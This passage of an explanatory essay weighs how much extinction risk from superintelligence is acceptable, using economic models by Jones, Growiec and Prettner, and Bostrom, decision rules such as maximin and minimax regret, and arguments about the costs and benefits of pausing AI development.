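An AI that could transform the economy might also cure diseases. If it cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the largest acceptable risk in Jones's model would rise from 4.9% to 29% with $\gamma = 2$, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with $\gamma = 3$.

Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate raises the value of the future from the equivalent of 50 years to about 67. That gain justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%, even if nobody gets any richer.

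Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk of extinction. Jones tries a much lower discount rate, with $\gamma = 2$ and infinite consumption. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%. Part of this rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow permanently faster when fewer people die. But Jones also describes a world with the same number of births each year, where someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

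In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. The models also leave out middling and miserable futures in which people survive, so an acceptable risk of extinction is not the same as an acceptable risk of a bad outcome.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept to get an AI that takes over the economy and makes it grow by 30% a year. Assuming $\gamma = 1.5$ and a discount rate of 3% a year, they find that the planner would go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away.

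With $\gamma = 2$, the limit falls to about one in 87,000, some 4,000 times stricter than Jones's 4.9%. Most of the gap comes from how each model sets the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. Jones estimates it from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set it at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. The value of life is then already at 99.998% of its maximum, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. But for an American who consumes \$40,000 a year, this would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year. Their limits are therefore probably too strict, even if they are right about $\gamma$.

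The results for $\gamma = 1$ are more useful. The planner would then accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if the only alternative were no such AI. Yet the same planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. A gamble can be better than nothing and still much worse than a safer version of the same project, so a favourable bet does not imply that people should hurry.

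Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than the planner, to make the choice. They think these leaders' careers suggest an unusually low fear of catastrophe.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because everyone alive today will die of something without a medical revolution. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

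He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability $x$ of killing everybody, increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. And if people discounted their own future at 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas would give about 44% even with the full 1,400 years, because most of the extra life is far in the future. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In a version of his model that allows for this reluctance, he finds that people should be more cautious, though not dramatically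 so.

Leaving out everyone not yet born matters even more. In a discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than their own years of healthy life. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

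Bostrom replied that he considers this only one part of a more complicated moral view, and that this part deserves a separate analysis. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means the 97% figure isn't enough to decide whether going ahead is right. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

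### Choosing without probabilities

These models need a probability of disaster, and some people think that nobody can give one. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing when the possible results are known but their probabilities are not. The table applies three of these rules to a choice between proceeding with superintelligence, delaying it for further research and then launching it, and stopping altogether. The scores are invented and range from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best outcome.

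| | AI is already safe enough | AI will be safe after more research | Nobody can make AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 | 30 |

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case result. Proceeding and delaying could both lead to extinction, while stopping guarantees 30, so stopping is the maximin choice.

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to choose the option with the highest weighted average of its best and worst results. With equal weights, proceeding scores 50, delaying 40 and stopping 30, so the choice is to proceed. A more pessimistic person, who gave the best result a weight below 30%, would stop.

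The statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice someone could have made with full knowledge. Proceeding could fall short by up to 80 points (middle column), stopping by up to 70 (first column) and delaying by up to 30 (last column), so delay is the choice under this rule.

Each rule is based on a sensible idea, but the three rules give three different answers. Those answers also depend heavily on the scores. If enough people died during a delay to lower its two scores from 80 to 45, the answer under minimax regret would be to proceed. The rules also leave out probability, so the answer under maximin would still be to stop even if the chance that nobody could make AI safe were one in a billion. The rules suit someone who knows nothing about the likelihoods, but anyone who can give even a wide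 range of probabilities would be ignoring information by using these rules.

A person who can't predict the outcome therefore needs a decision rule to justify either caution or going ahead. Choosing the Hurwicz rule with equal weights on the best and worst outcomes is a decision to be fairly optimistic.

### If standing still is not an option

The bottom row of the table assumes that stopping is safe. Cowen denied this in his March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, arguing that the old stasis is ending anyway. Bostrom argues that the world without superintelligence is not safe either.

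If stopping could also end in extinction, such as through an engineered plague, all three options have a worst score of 0 and maximin ranks them equally. Cowen's argument is a good reply to people who compare AI with a world where nothing goes wrong. But it only lowers the estimate of how much risk going ahead adds. If there is a 5% chance of catastrophe without superintelligence and a 20% chance with it, going ahead adds 15 percentage points, not 20.

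The dangers on the two sides may also be very unequal. Cowen mostly describes the end of stasis as war, disorder and the decline of American power, which people have survived before. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity could expect to last at least several hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks. Even after they divide this figure by ten or a hundred to allow for nuclear and biological weapons, they think uncontrolled AI would be far more dangerous. Their guess about AI is no firmer than anyone else's, but Cowen's argument needs a comparison like this, and he doesn't provide one.

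Even if nobody can stop AI, people can still affect how it arrives. Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen in 2023 that "we're taking the plunge", and thought a permanent halt was unrealistic. Advances in chips and methods make powerful systems easier to build every year, so a country that broke an agreement to stop could quickly overtake those that kept it. But Aschenbrenner compared Cowen's attitude to that of the German health minister in March 2020. According to Aschenbrenner, the minister said there was no need to act on Covid because it wasn't a worry, and two days later said there was no need because it was inevitable.

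Governments could help by speeding up vaccines. Aschenbrenner wanted a similar effort for AI, with billions of dollars for research on controlling it. He also wanted companies to promise not to release a model if independent auditors found that it could do catastrophic damage and it then failed its safety checks. Neither measure requires halting AI development. He thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little, but that a later pause could make sense once researchers had better work to do during it.

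### What delay brings and what it costs

Bostrom's timing model shows when waiting is worthwhile for people alive today. Suppose launching superintelligence now would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. The best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch and lived very long lives.

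| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If research makes no progress, waiting brings nothing, and the model recommends launching at once unless the risk is above 97%.

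The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. But he also says about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die several decades from now. With the lower rate, the best wait in the 50% example rises from about nine years to about twenty, or a little less if we account for people now alive getting older.

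Counting future generations lengthens the wait further. The main drawback of delay is then the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), humanity's chance of survival in the same example is highest with a delay of about 38 years, by which time the risk from AI would be below 1%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's framework to cover pauses and, after correcting a programming error in August 2025, also found cases in which the best choice includes one.

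People can also use a delay to learn which kind of world they are in. In the table of options, delaying ends in extinction if nobody can make AI safe, because people launch it anyway. If research revealed the danger in time, they could stop instead, and the score for delaying in that case might rise from 0 to about 25. Delay would then also come out ahead under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, by 52.5 to 50. Uncertainty is valuable to an investor because the investor can walk away, and this kind of delay gives people back that ability.

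Bostrom adds safety tests to his model for this reason. The simulated tests are crude. They can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, the best policy in the model is to launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date fixed in advance. He also says that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. If strong unpredictability were true, tests would be useless, because no result could be evidence of what a system would do. Bostrom argued in 1998 that such complete ignorance would remove any reason to try to steer the outcome.

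He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. This advice assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it and will be willing to delay the full release of an enormously valuable product.

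Waiting is worse for some people than for others. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live to see a late one. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. However, old people often care about their grandchildren, who would benefit from a longer delay, and young people often care about parents who may not have long to live.

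A delay can also go wrong. If governments ban large AI projects but chips keep improving, progress may be sudden and dangerous when the ban ends. Development might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries, and a worldwide ban might require surveillance that continues after it is no longer needed. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that any developer's current lead is only a few months.
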